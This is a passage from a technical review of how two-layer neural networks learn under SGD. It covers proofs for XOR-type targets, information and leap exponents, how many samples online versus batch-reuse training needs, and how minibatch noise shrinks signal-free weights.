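A neuron in S that points towards μ₁ is active on nearly every example in the cluster at μ₁ and on almost none in the opposite cluster at −μ₁. Its w_sig therefore grows at a rate of 0.35·|a|·g, where g measures how much error remains on the cluster, and |a| grows at 0.35·|w_sig|·g. The cluster with the smallest margin has the most error left, so its neurons grow fastest and the four margins even out.

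Examples at ±μ₂ have the other label. They activate the neuron only through w_opp or w_perp, and each time they do, the gradient shrinks whichever part caused the activation. Glasgow shows that a weighted sum of the squares of w_opp and w_perp decreases.

The neurons outside S could still become large relative to those in S, because nothing forces them to shrink. Suppose the output weights were fixed at ±1. A neuron in S of length 1 and a leftover neuron of length 0.01 could both lengthen at the same constant speed. By the time the first reached 2, the second could be at 1.01, and the ratio between them would have dropped from 100 to about 2. When both layers train, a longer neuron also has a larger output weight, so each neuron grows at a rate proportional to its length. By the time the first neuron has doubled, the second has grown to at most about 0.02, and the ratio is still at least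 about 100. This is why it is enough for a fraction of the neurons to learn the signal. Glasgow notes that the proof's tools would not work with a fixed second layer unless the four clusters could be kept closely balanced in some other way.

### How many examples it takes

The theorem sets θ = 1/log(d)^C for a large constant C and requires

- a fresh batch of at least d/θ examples at each step (the proof of the first phase uses d/θ²);
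- a width between 1/θ and d^C;
- a step size between d^(−C) and θ.

The population loss then falls to nearly zero within C·log(d)/η steps, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The batch size times the number of steps is d·polylog(d), meaning d times a power of log(d).

Kernel methods, including networks in the lazy regime, need about d² examples for the same task because their fixed features have to cover every product of two coordinates, about 500,000 when d = 1,000. According to Glasgow, earlier proofs that about d examples suffice either changed the network or the training method substantially, or used an algorithm that had information about which coordinate axes the data followed. Any method that treats all directions alike needs at least about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

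The theorem describes scaling at very large d and implies little about a network of ordinary size. With the constants in the proof as written, C is well above 1,000, so at d = 1,000,000 the starting length θ would be below 10^(−1000). That is far too small to use in practice, and the batch size d/θ² would exceed 10^2006.

The count also assumes that the network never uses an example twice. With a fixed training set, the sample gradient is close to the population gradient at every setting of the weights only with about d² examples or more, so a proof that reuses data needs a different argument. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) gives such a proof for an easier, linear target. It studies two ReLU neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights both train by gradient descent on a fixed training set. From a small random start, the neurons turn towards the target and learn it when the number of examples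 exceeds a constant times d. The training time depends on the logarithm of the starting scale, as it does for two-layer linear networks.

### Inputs close to the boundary

On ±1 inputs, every example falls clearly in one of the four clusters. With Gaussian inputs and the label −sign(x₁x₂), many examples lie arbitrarily close to the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, where the label changes, so there is no minimum margin. Glasgow expected the first phase to extend to Gaussian inputs but knew no direct way to extend the second, because w_sig might grow in the wrong direction if the cluster margins became very unequal.

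*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the argument to Gaussian inputs. The first phase works as before, except that w_sig grows at a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.40. The rates differ by a factor of 2/π because the average of |x₁x₂| is 2/π for Gaussian inputs and 1 for ±1 inputs. Later, individual neurons grow at different speeds, so the proof stops tracking each one and groups them into four blocks by the sign of the output weight and the side on which each neuron started. The blocks are statistically identical apart from a rotation, so their averages of |a|·|w_sig| stay nearly equal even though single neurons differ. This near-equality prevents the imbalance that worried Glasgow.

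The number of examples is again d·polylog(d), but the bound on the final loss is only of order 1/√(log log d). This is about 0.62 at d = 10⁶ and 0.43 at d = 10¹⁰⁰, so the bound hardly improves over any practical range of dimensions. Most of the remaining loss comes from examples near the boundary. For an input whose first two coordinates both exceed some fixed size, the trained network gives the right label with probability tending to 1.

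Braun and Imaizumi also trained a network of 400 neurons on 600-dimensional inputs, with θ and η both at 0.01 and batches of 82,000. The neurons lined up with the four directions, the blocks grew at similar rates, and the total weight on irrelevant coordinates stayed small. The run does not test the saving in examples, because at a growth rate of 0.25 the first phase alone takes more than a thousand steps, or roughly 100 million examples, which is far more than d² = 360,000.

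Variations on the setup give some idea of how far the result extends. It held for other input distributions if they were symmetric across the four directions. Inputs with unequal variances still led to the right boundary, but the weights moved in a less orderly way. Flipping 5% of the labels degraded test performance significantly, although the learned boundary was only slightly off. When the true boundary was a sine curve, the network learned only a straight-line approximation.

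### When a simpler feature is available

The XOR result also depends on the other coordinates being uninformative. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) keeps Glasgow's task and network but lets x₃ agree with the label on all but a fraction λ of examples. The target still does not depend on x₃, but x₃ is no longer signal-free because it correlates with the label.

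This correlation is linear, so the average gradient pushes the weight on x₃ at a rate of about a(1 − 2λ)/2, however small the weight is. For λ near zero, that weight reaches θ at about t = 1.8 for any d, whereas w_sig takes until t = 11 when d = 10,000. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log(d), the network correctly classifies nearly all the examples where x₃ agrees with the label and misclassifies nearly all the others, after about as much data as it would have needed to learn XOR alone. Once the network fits the majority with a large margin, those examples produce little gradient, and w_sig stays suppressed.

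The evidence for a constant λ is only preliminary, and it suggests that the network eventually learns XOR as well but keeps the weight on x₃.

### Which neurons win

Under the XOR equations, a neuron that starts with twice as much w_sig as another reaches each stage of growth ln(2)/0.40 ≈ 1.7 units of time earlier. Once w_sig has overtaken w_perp, the product |a|·|w| grows at a rate of 0.71, so this lead makes the neuron's contribution to the output about 3.4 times the other's. When the loss drops, growth slows for both neurons, and the gap remains.

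*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) derives a similar rule for ReLU networks on general two-class data and tests it on images. Let δ be the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and its current target direction, which is an average of the inputs that activate the neuron, weighted by their errors and signed by class. Just before the loss drops, the product of the lengths of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows like e^(k·cos(δ)·t), where k is the same for all neurons that share a target direction. If kt is 10, this product grows e³ ≈ 20 times as much for a neuron with cos(δ) = 0.9 as for one with cos(δ) = 0.6. The fastest-growing neurons then reduce the error, which slows the growth of every neuron in the group and leaves the slower ones near their starting size.

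Pinson offers this as an explanation for "lottery tickets". Frankle and Carbin found in 2019 that a large network contains a much smaller one that performs about as well when trained alone from the same starting weights. People usually find these subnetworks by training the large network and removing its smallest weights. On Pinson's account, the surviving neurons are those that happened to start at a small angle to a useful direction.

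Pinson trained a network with a hidden layer of 250 neurons to separate greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cats from those of cars and birds. With 200 training images and very small initial weights, the angle at initialisation already predicted to a large degree which neurons would end up largest, and the angle at step 500, while the loss was still flat, predicted it very well. By the end of training, many neurons pointed in almost the same direction. Merging those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 left 150 neurons and raised the loss by 0.1%.

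The effect was weaker under more ordinary conditions. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the initial plateau in the loss disappeared and merging neurons changed the loss, though the early angles still correlated with the final sizes. With 2,000 images, the exponential pattern was even fainter.

Even with a very small initialisation, the angles of neurons early in training cannot identify every neuron that will eventually grow. Groups of neurons that learn different parts of the task grow at different speeds, so pruning small neurons early may remove a slow group before it starts to grow. The target directions can also move after the loss starts to fall, so a neuron that started at a bad angle may later be well aligned.

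## How much fresh data does it take to find the signal?

A neuron's starting angle to the signal also affects how many examples it needs. As in the XOR task, a random start has an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of about 1/√d with the signal. For d = 10,000, the angle is 89.4°. The average gradient is weak at this angle, and the noise from single examples is far larger. Online SGD uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

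Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how many fresh samples a single neuron needs to find the signal when its weight vector w always has length 1. Fixing the length stops w from growing, so it can only change direction. A small neuron's weight vector also changes direction while the neuron's output is still negligible.

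### One step of the overlap

Suppose the target is y = φ(v·x), where v is a hidden direction of length 1 and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The overlap is m = w·v. For each new example, training computes the gradient G, keeps only the part of it perpendicular to w, subtracts η times that part from w, and divides the result by its length. Before the division the length is √(1 + η²|G|²), or about 1 + ½η²|G|², so

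m ← m − η G·v − ½η²|G|² m

The average of −G·v near m = 0 is c·m^(k−1), where c is a positive constant and k is a whole number that depends on the target. Write ξ for the random remainder, which has mean zero. G has d components, each with a mean square of about V, so |G|² averages Vd. The update becomes

m ← m + ηc m^(k−1) + ηξ − ½η²Vd·m

The three added terms are the pull of the signal, random noise, and shrinkage. The shrinkage comes from the mean square of the noise. Each example pushes w in a nearly random direction, almost perpendicular to v. These pushes cancel on average, but their squared lengths add up and make w longer. Dividing w by its length then reduces its overlap with v.

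Take y = ((v·x)² − 1)/√2 and a neuron with the same function, trained to increase E[y f]. Then k = 2, c = 2, V = 2, and ξ has a typical size of 3.2. For d = 1,000 and a starting overlap of 0.032, one step contributes:

| Step size η | Pull | Shrinkage | Typical random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0000006 | 0.000000003 | 0.00003 |
| 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |

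The pull is proportional to η and the shrinkage to η²d, so they are equal at η = 2/d = 0.002. With a larger step, the overlap shrinks on average. In general the pull wins only if

η < 2c m^(k−2) / (Vd)

For k = 2, this limit on the step size is of order 1/d at every small overlap. For k = 1, a larger step would work at the start, but the neuron would then stall before reaching a constant overlap, so the limit is again of order 1/d. For k of 3 or more, the limit is tightest at the start, where m^(k−2) is d^(−(k−2)/2), so the step must be of order d^(−k/2). *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) uses the same step size, with an extra factor of 1/log d when k = 2.

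### Why the random parts average out

In the first row of the table, the random part is 50 times as large as the pull. But each example is new and independent of the current weights, so ξ averages zero whatever happened before. After n steps the total pull is proportional to n and the total random part only to √n, so the two are equal after about 2,500 steps. The overlap takes 50,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, and by then the random parts add up to about 0.007, well below the starting overlap of 0.032.

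With η = 0.001, the random parts of the updates add up to 0.1 within 1,000 steps. That is three times the starting overlap, so the signal no longer controls the early path. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore require the accumulated noise to stay below the starting overlap throughout the search, which in this example means a step size of about 1/(100d) rather than 1/d.

The same equation describes a signal-free direction if we set the pull to zero. At each step, random pushes add η²V to the mean square of its overlap, and the shrinkage removes η²Vd times that mean square. The two balance when the overlap is about 1/√d, its typical size at initialisation. Signal-free overlaps therefore stay near that size for any small enough η, although the noise here never vanishes, whereas it can when the weights are near zero.

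### The information exponent

The number k is the information exponent, which was 3 for the target x₁x₂x₃. Hermite polynomials, which define it exactly, are a family of polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on) whose members are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. If the neuron uses the same function φ as the target, then

E[y f] = u₀² + u₁²m + u₂²m² + u₃²m³ + …

where uⱼ is the coefficient of φ on the normalised polynomial of degree j. The information exponent is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, with a nonzero coefficient. Ben Arous and colleagues derive how much data each exponent requires:

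| Target φ(z) | Information exponent | E[y f] | Examples needed, up to logarithms | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | m | d | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | 1 + 2m² | d | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 6m³ | d² | 1,000,000 |

For k of 3 or more, the number of fresh samples needed is about d^(k−1). With a pull of ηc m^(k−1), the overlap takes about 1/((k−2)cη m₀^(k−2)) steps to escape from a starting value m₀. Substituting η = d^(−k/2) and m₀ = d^(−1/2) gives d^(k−1), ignoring constants.

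A small change in the target can move it to a different row. The cubic z³ has exponent 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, and the 3z part is linear. ReLU also has exponent 1.

For k = 2, online SGD needs more than a constant multiple of d examples. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that it fails with far fewer than d log d and succeeds with more than d(log d)². For k ≥ 3, they prove that it succeeds with more than d^(k−1)(log d)² examples and, if the step size is small enough, fails with fewer than d^(k−1). For step sizes up to order 1/d, they prove failure only below d^(k/2). *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound of roughly d^(k−1) steps (or d when k = 1) for ordinary SGD, which doesn't renormalise the weights.

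*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) gives an example closer to images. Its two input classes look the same after any shift and differ only in their phases, the positions of the waves that make them up. The task has information exponent 4, and the paper proves that online SGD needs a number of examples cubic in the dimension when the inputs have equal variance.

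The sample counts assume that the neuron starts with a positive overlap, but half of all random starts have a negative one. For even k this is harmless, because the neuron finds −v instead. It is also harmless for k = 1, because the pull has the same strength at every small overlap and carries the neuron through zero towards v. For odd k of 3 or more, the pull moves a negative overlap towards zero but fades as the overlap approaches zero. In a wide layer, about half the neurons start with a positive overlap.

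The counts also assume that the neuron's activation suits the target. If the two functions differ, each coefficient uⱼ² becomes the product of a target coefficient and a neuron coefficient, so a degree contributes only if both functions contain it. A linear neuron trained on z² − 1 has a flat population loss, and its weights drift at random. If the degree-2 product is positive and the degree-4 product is equally large but negative, the overlap rises to 1/√2 and stays there.

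### Where the data go

For k = 3 the pull is proportional to m², so the overlap m grows faster as it gets larger. Doubling it from its starting value takes half the search time, and the next doubling takes a quarter. Once the overlap reaches a constant size such as 0.5, a step of order 1/d is safe again, and order d more examples are enough to complete the descent for any k. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, the search takes about a million examples and the descent takes thousands.

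Ben Arous and colleagues showed this difference in simulations with d = 3,000. From random starts, they used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and the search took up almost all of them. The search time varied a lot between runs. When the neuron started at an overlap of 0.5, training converged quickly for both targets, and every run stayed close to the path that the population loss predicts.

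For k = 2, the ratio of search time to descent time grows as log d, so the search dominates only in very high dimensions. In the earlier example with η = 0.00001 and d = 1,000, the pull alone takes 145,000 steps to raise the overlap to 0.5 and another 83,000 to raise it to 0.95. The search takes 64% of the steps, and this share rises to 79% at d = 1,000,000.

### Staircases and parities

When a target depends on several coordinates, learning one of them can make the next easier. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1:

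- the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- the sparse parity x₁x₂x₃x₄

Kernel methods need on the order of d⁴ examples or features to learn either the staircase or the parity. Online SGD needs about d steps for the staircase and about d³, up to logarithms, for the parity.

For the parity, the average push on w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃w₄. When every weight is near 1/√d, this product is about d^(−3/2), or 0.001 for d = 100. All four weights have to grow together, and the parity needs as many samples as a target with information exponent 4. In the staircase, the term x₁ pushes w₁ at a constant rate. Once w₁ is large, the term x₁x₂ pushes w₂ at a rate proportional to w₁, however small w₂ is. The weights w₃ and w₄ then grow in the same way.

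Abbe and colleagues measure this with the leap exponent. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any term of the target adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity. For Gaussian inputs, a Hermite polynomial of degree k in one coordinate counts as k new coordinates, so for a target with one hidden direction the leap equals the information exponent. A target with leap L requires d^(L−1) steps up to logarithmic factors, or d steps if L is 1. The XOR target x₁x₂ has a leap of 2, which agrees with the d·polylog(d) training examples in Glasgow's theorem.

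Adding an easier term to a target can therefore reduce the number of training steps needed. At d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ takes about 10⁹ steps, while x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has a leap of 2, takes about 1,000.

The general rule is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it for two-layer networks with smooth activations and Gaussian inputs. The proof assumes that the layers are trained one at a time with an extra projection step, and it covers only a restricted class of targets whose leaps grow as training proceeds. They also simulated ordinary SGD on both layers, using 300 neurons, d = 100, and a target with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The loss plateaued before the network learned each term and then dropped, and the plateau lengths were consistent with d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

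### Many directions of unequal strength

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a target that is a sum of P even functions, each with an information exponent above 2 and each depending on its own hidden direction. The directions are perpendicular to one another and have strengths a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ a_P. In the network, a neuron with weights w contributes |w|²σ(w·x/|w|), so w sets both the neuron's direction and its output weight. All neurons start at a tiny length, a negative power of d, and train together by ordinary online SGD on squared error.

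Take the degree-4 Hermite polynomial as σ, and let s be a neuron's squared overlap with a direction of strength a. While s is small, gradient flow gives

ds/dt = 8a s², so s(t) = 1 / (1/s₀ − 8at)

This is faster than exponential growth, and the formula diverges at t = 1/(8a s₀). If s₀ = 0.001, s has only doubled halfway to that time. It reaches 0.01 after 90% of the time and 0.1 after 99%.

The neuron's length |w| barely changes during the search. While the output is small, the same equations keep |w|⁴(1 − s) constant, so |w|² has grown by only 41% when s reaches ½. As in silent alignment, the neuron first turns and then lengthens, but here the turning takes most of the time.

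The escape time depends on the product a·s₀, so a weaker direction can be learned first if some neuron starts close to it. Ren and colleagues order the neuron-direction pairs by this product to match each direction with the neuron that will learn it. Every other overlap has to stay small, including a neuron's overlaps with directions that other neurons will learn. Under the equation above, an overlap whose a·s₀ is 10% lower than that of the first to escape has grown only tenfold by the time the first escapes, whatever d is. If d is large, ten times 1/d is still close to zero. Under exponential growth, it would be hard to guarantee that the other overlaps stay small, because an overlap with a 10% lower rate would grow 500-fold while the fastest grew 1,000-fold.

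What happens after the winner escapes depends on the kind of overlap:

- Other neurons that were turning towards the same direction stop, because the remaining error no longer contains it.
- The winner's overlaps with other directions shrink towards zero, because the squares of all its overlaps add up to at most 1.
- Overlaps between leftover neurons and weaker directions grow too slowly to escape before the run ends.

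When two rivals have similar escape times, noise could change which one escapes first. The argument of Ben Arous and colleagues keeps the random terms below half of the starting value, which determines escape times only up to a constant factor. Ren and colleagues need escape times accurate to within the gap between rivals, so they multiply the step size by the square of that gap. They prove that the selected neurons converge and that the lengths of the unused ones stay near zero.

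Learning a direction of strength a takes about d^(k−1)/a² examples, times a power of P. If the strengths fall off as a_p ∝ p^(−β) with β above ½, the network learns the p-th direction at a time proportional to p^β, and the directions it hasn't yet learned contribute a loss proportional to p^(1−2β). The loss therefore falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons. The network learns each direction abruptly, but the many drops in loss add up to a smooth power law. For β = 0.8, the loss falls as t^(−0.75) at a fixed step size. If we choose the step size to suit the number of examples n, it falls as n^(−0.375), so ten times as much data cuts the loss by a factor of 2.4.

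Ren and colleagues checked the power law in a simulation with d = 2,048 and 1,024 directions, and measured roughly the predicted slope. They ran gradient descent on the population loss, so the simulation doesn't test how many examples are needed. The theorem also requires d to be at least of order P²⁴, which for ten directions is 10²⁴, far beyond any real network. Dandi and colleagues, whose Neural LoFi algorithm finds directions from E[y z zᵀ], estimate that the i-th direction needs about d·i^(2γ) examples when the strengths fall as i^(−γ). This also scales as one over the strength squared, but with d in place of d^(k−1), because their method covers only directions that appear in the quadratic term.

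### Using the same examples again

Gradient methods can succeed with fewer examples than these counts. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) proved in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that online SGD needs only about d^(k/2) examples if it trains on a smoothed loss, which averages the loss over nearby weight vectors. This matches a lower bound for methods that learn about the target only through its correlations with functions of the input. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reusing examples could reach this bound but not beat it.

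Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, disproved the conjecture. The reason is easiest to see with one neuron that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on the same example. If σ is the activation, the first step gives w = ησ′(0)y x. The second step adds

η y σ′(ησ′(0)|x|² y) x

Since |x|² is about d, a step size of order 1/d makes the argument of σ′ a constant times y. The second step therefore multiplies x by a nonlinear function of y, even though the loss is linear in y. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324. If the nonlinear function includes a y³ term, the average step has a component along the signal. If the second step used a fresh example, w·x would contain no term from that example's y.

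Dandi, Troiani and colleagues prove that two large gradient steps on the same batch of order d examples give a constant overlap with the signal direction for a broad class of targets. In simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron partly learned the direction for the target z³ − 3z in two steps, while a neuron trained on fresh batches learned nothing. Neither learned the degree-4 Hermite polynomial, which is even, so any function of y is also even in z and has zero correlation with z.

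Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) go beyond partial overlap in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*. They prove that a two-layer network trained with reused minibatches reaches a small error on new examples for any polynomial of one hidden direction, using about d examples, up to logarithms. For other targets, the number of examples needed depends on the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of y can produce and is at most 2 for every polynomial. Their algorithm trains the layers separately and gives the neurons specially randomised activations. They also ran experiments with a plain ReLU network of 1,024 neurons and the target z³ − 3z. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset reached a low test error with a number of examples proportional to d, while online SGD achieved no overlap with the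 hidden direction even with on the order of d² examples.

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds a transition between the information and generative exponents as the learning rate changes, so the learning rate affects which one applies. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) adds that reusing a batch may not be optimal for targets with a generative exponent of 3 or more.

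Most of these proofs cover narrow networks. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, take the number of neurons N, the number of examples n and the dimension d to infinity in fixed proportion, and follow two gradient steps on the first layer. The first step adds one direction to the weights, the correlation vector X₁ᵀy₁/n₁ of its batch, which contains only the linear part of the target. If the step sizes are N^(α₁) and N^(α₂), with both exponents below ½, the second step can add up to

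⌊α₂ / (½ − α₁)⌋

further directions, where the brackets mean rounding down. If α₁ + α₂ is below ½ it adds none, and two steps on the same batch are equivalent to one longer step.

The new directions can overlap with a hidden direction whose information exponent is above 1 if the batch is reused, but not if it is fresh, whatever the step sizes. For z³ − 3z the overlap first appears in the second added direction, so the formula has to give at least 2. Moniri and Hassani tested α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, which give exactly 2, with 20,000 neurons, 40,000 examples and d = 14,000. The second-largest singular direction of the trained weights aligned with the target when they reused the batch, but no direction aligned when they used a fresh one.

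Targets that are even functions need many passes over the data. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies y = z², for which online SGD needs about d log d examples. The paper proves that full-batch gradient flow on the correlation loss, with w kept at length 1, also fails with far fewer than d log d examples. This flow is power iteration on the sample average of y x xᵀ, and it fails because a few examples with very large y dominate that matrix. With d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, the largest y is typically about 12. That example contributes about 12,000 along its own input vector, while all the examples together contribute about 6,000 along the signal.

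Truncating the quadratic so that y cannot become very large removes the problem. Full-batch training then reaches a constant overlap with order d examples, while online SGD on the same truncated function still needs d log d. The same team also proves that, with small initial weights and squared error, full-batch training recovers the direction exactly with order d examples and order log d steps. The number of steps also grows with log d for the population loss.

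### Inputs with unequal variance

The dimension d enters the overlap recursion through both the starting overlap of 1/√d and the shrinkage ½η²Vd·m. Both terms change when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) analyse this case in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, for one ReLU neuron trained by ordinary SGD without renormalisation. They measure overlap as the correlation between w·x and v·x, which equals the cosine of the angle between w and v when the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

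In their bound, the sum of the variances divided by the largest one takes the place of d. They call this kind of quantity an effective dimension. If the signal direction has a variance of the same order as the largest, the count for k of 3 or more is about

(effective dimension) × m₀^(−2(k−2))

where m₀ is the starting overlap. For equal variances this gives d^(k−1) again. Now take 10,000 inputs, of which 100 have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.01, and let the signal lie along one of the first 100. The effective dimension is 199 and the starting overlap is about 0.07. For k = 3 the count is about 40,000, compared with 10⁸ when all variances are equal.

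The saving depends on the signal lying where the inputs vary most. The theorem excludes signals along directions of very small variance. For these, Braun and colleagues suggest first estimating the covariance and using it to correct the inputs. Ordinary SGD adapts to the variances without being given them, whereas earlier work showed that training on the sphere fails unless the algorithm uses the covariance.

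## What does minibatch noise do to directions without signal?

When a neuron's weight vector has a fixed length of 1, the mean square of the noise reduces the vector's overlap with the signal. If the length can change, the same term affects the size of the weights. Its effect on a signal-free direction depends on whether the noise fades as the weights approach zero.

### Noise that fades and noise that does not

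Suppose we train the same linear neuron, f(x) = a(w·x), on the three-signal target with one fresh example per step. While the output is small, each example changes w₅₀₀ by ηa·y·x₅₀₀, which averages zero and has a typical size of 2.3ηa.

If a is fixed at 1, every example moves w₅₀₀ by about 2.3η, however small w₅₀₀ is. These moves form a random walk with a typical size of 2.3η√n after n steps. With η = 0.0001, a thousand steps take w₁ to about 0.2 and w₅₀₀ to about ±0.007. Starting w₅₀₀ at 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.001 barely changes this. For a given training time ηn, the size of the random walk is proportional to √(η/b), where b is the batch size, so only smaller steps or larger batches reduce it.

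If a also starts at 10⁻⁶, each example moves w₅₀₀ by only about 2.3η × 10⁻⁶. The noise shrinks with the weights and disappears when both layers are at zero.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, distinguish Type-I saddles, where the gradient noise persists, from Type-II saddles, where it vanishes. They prove that if the activation is roughly linear near zero, the point where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero is a Type-II saddle unless it is a local minimum, for any data and any differentiable loss. Small initialisation in both layers therefore starts a network near a Type-II saddle. In their experiment with a ReLU network, every SGD run began to leave a Type-I saddle immediately, while runs near a Type-II saddle, where two neurons were identical, stayed for a long time before leaving.

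### The typical weight shrinks

Suppose the neuron has one input and its two weights are equal, a = w. Each step then multiplies w by a random factor:

w ← w(1 + ηs)

where s is the product of the error and the input, averaged over the batch. Repeated multiplication is easier to follow in logarithms, because the logarithms of the factors add up. On average, log w changes per step by

E[log(1 + ηs)] ≈ ηE[s] − ½η²E[s²]

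If a minibatch step multiplies a weight by 1 + s, where s is small, the expected change in the log of the weight's size is about E[s] − E[s²]/2. The first term is the signal, which is zero in a signal-free direction. The second term comes from the mean-square noise and is never positive, so noise tends to shrink the weight. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original weight.

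Let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability and let η = 0.1, so that each step multiplies w by 1.1 or 0.9. The average change in log w is about −0.005 per step, so after 2,000 steps a typical w has shrunk to about e^(−10), or 0.00004, of its starting value. Yet the mean of w over runs has not changed, because the two factors average to 1, and the mean of w² has grown 440-million-fold. Both means come mostly from rare runs in which w grows very large. Half of the mean of w comes from the roughly four runs in a million in which w ends more than about 20,000 times larger than it started.

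HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) use this random walk to introduce their analysis of label noise in *Shape Matters*. They prove that w goes to zero by tracking the average of √w, which falls at every step because the square root curves downwards. In our example, this average falls to 8% of its starting value after 2,000 steps. Since √w cannot be negative, at most 8% of runs can then have w above its starting value.

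*Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) draws the same distinction between typical growth and growth of the mean, using the process exp(B_t − t/4), where B_t is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk). The mean of this process grows like e^(t/4), but almost every path goes to zero.

Now add a signal, so that s has mean μ. In the example with η = 0.1, w typically grows only if μ is above about 0.05. In general the condition is

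μ > ½ηE[s²]

A larger batch lowers the threshold by reducing E[s²]. When the noise is much larger than the signal, E[s²] is nearly proportional to 1/b, so the threshold depends on the ratio η/b.

For the diagonal network wᵢ = uᵢ² and the three-signal target, s is 2y·xᵢ at the start, so E[s²] is 21 for an irrelevant coordinate. With η = 0.01 and a batch size of 1, u₁ grows from 0.001 to its final size in roughly 200 steps. In that time, noise shrinks a typical irrelevant uᵢ by 19% and leaves about two-thirds of them between 0.4 and 1.6 times their starting size. The largest of the 997 irrelevant uᵢ has probably grown about sixfold, which raises its coefficient from 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻⁵, still far smaller than the signal coefficients.

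### Stochastic collapse

Chen and colleagues turned the logarithm argument into a condition on the loss. Weights at zero stay there under SGD, and the researchers asked when zero also attracts nearby weights, meaning that runs starting close enough to zero stay close to it forever with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

They replace SGD with a differential equation that has a random term. For a single weight θ near zero, the equation is

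dθ = −L″(0)θ dt + √(D″(0))·θ dB

L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero. D(θ) is η/(2b) times the mean square of the one-example gradient noise, and dB is a small random Gaussian step. Both random and average motion are proportional to θ, as in the product above. Zero attracts the weight if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and repels it if the sum is negative. Here L″(0) is −μ, and ½D″(0) is the mean-square noise term divided by η², times η, so the condition is the threshold from the previous pages in another form. It can hold when L″(0) is negative, which means that SGD can settle at a point where the average loss would fall if the weight moved.

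Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ and the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. They add noise of size ζθ, and the long-run distribution of θ can be calculated exactly. For μ = 1 and a positive start, runs concentrate around 0.87 when ζ = 0.5. At ζ = 1 the most likely value is zero, although the weight still sometimes moves well away from it. At ζ = √2 the distribution collapses onto zero.

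For a two-layer linear network on whitened data, noise of amplitude ζ gives a minimum strength for learnable directions. If the weights start balanced and aligned with the data, a direction whose singular value is below

½ηζ²

shrinks towards zero instead of growing. Without noise, only early stopping would keep such a direction out. With noise, it decays for as long as the step size stays large.

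The directions that decay also take longer to grow after the learning rate drops. Suppose ½ηζ² is 0.2 and a direction has singular value 0.1. Its typical strength shrinks like e^(−0.2t), so after 50 units of time it is e^(−10) times its starting value. If we then divide η by ten, the threshold falls to 0.02 and the direction grows like e^(0.16t). It needs another 62 units to return to its starting size. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why training for a long time at a high learning rate before lowering it often improves accuracy on new examples, since the weak directions, which mostly fit errors in the targets, have shrunk too much to recover before training ends.

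They tested the idea on two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), after replacing ReLU with a smoother activation. They counted the independent neurons in each layer, leaving out neurons with very small weights and counting near-copies once. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In a second experiment, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but runs that stayed at a learning rate of 0.1 for longer before dropping to 0.01 ended with higher test accuracy and fewer independent neurons.

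The effect of batch size fits the theory less well. If η/b determined the outcome, reducing the batch size should have had a similar effect to raising the learning rate, but changing the batch size shifted the counts in complicated ways. The counts also include both neurons that vanished and neurons that became copies of one another, so they do not separately measure what happened near zero. In more than one dimension, the theory gives only a sufficient condition for attraction, because noise may outweigh the signal in some directions but not others.

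### Large steps and the Lyapunov exponent

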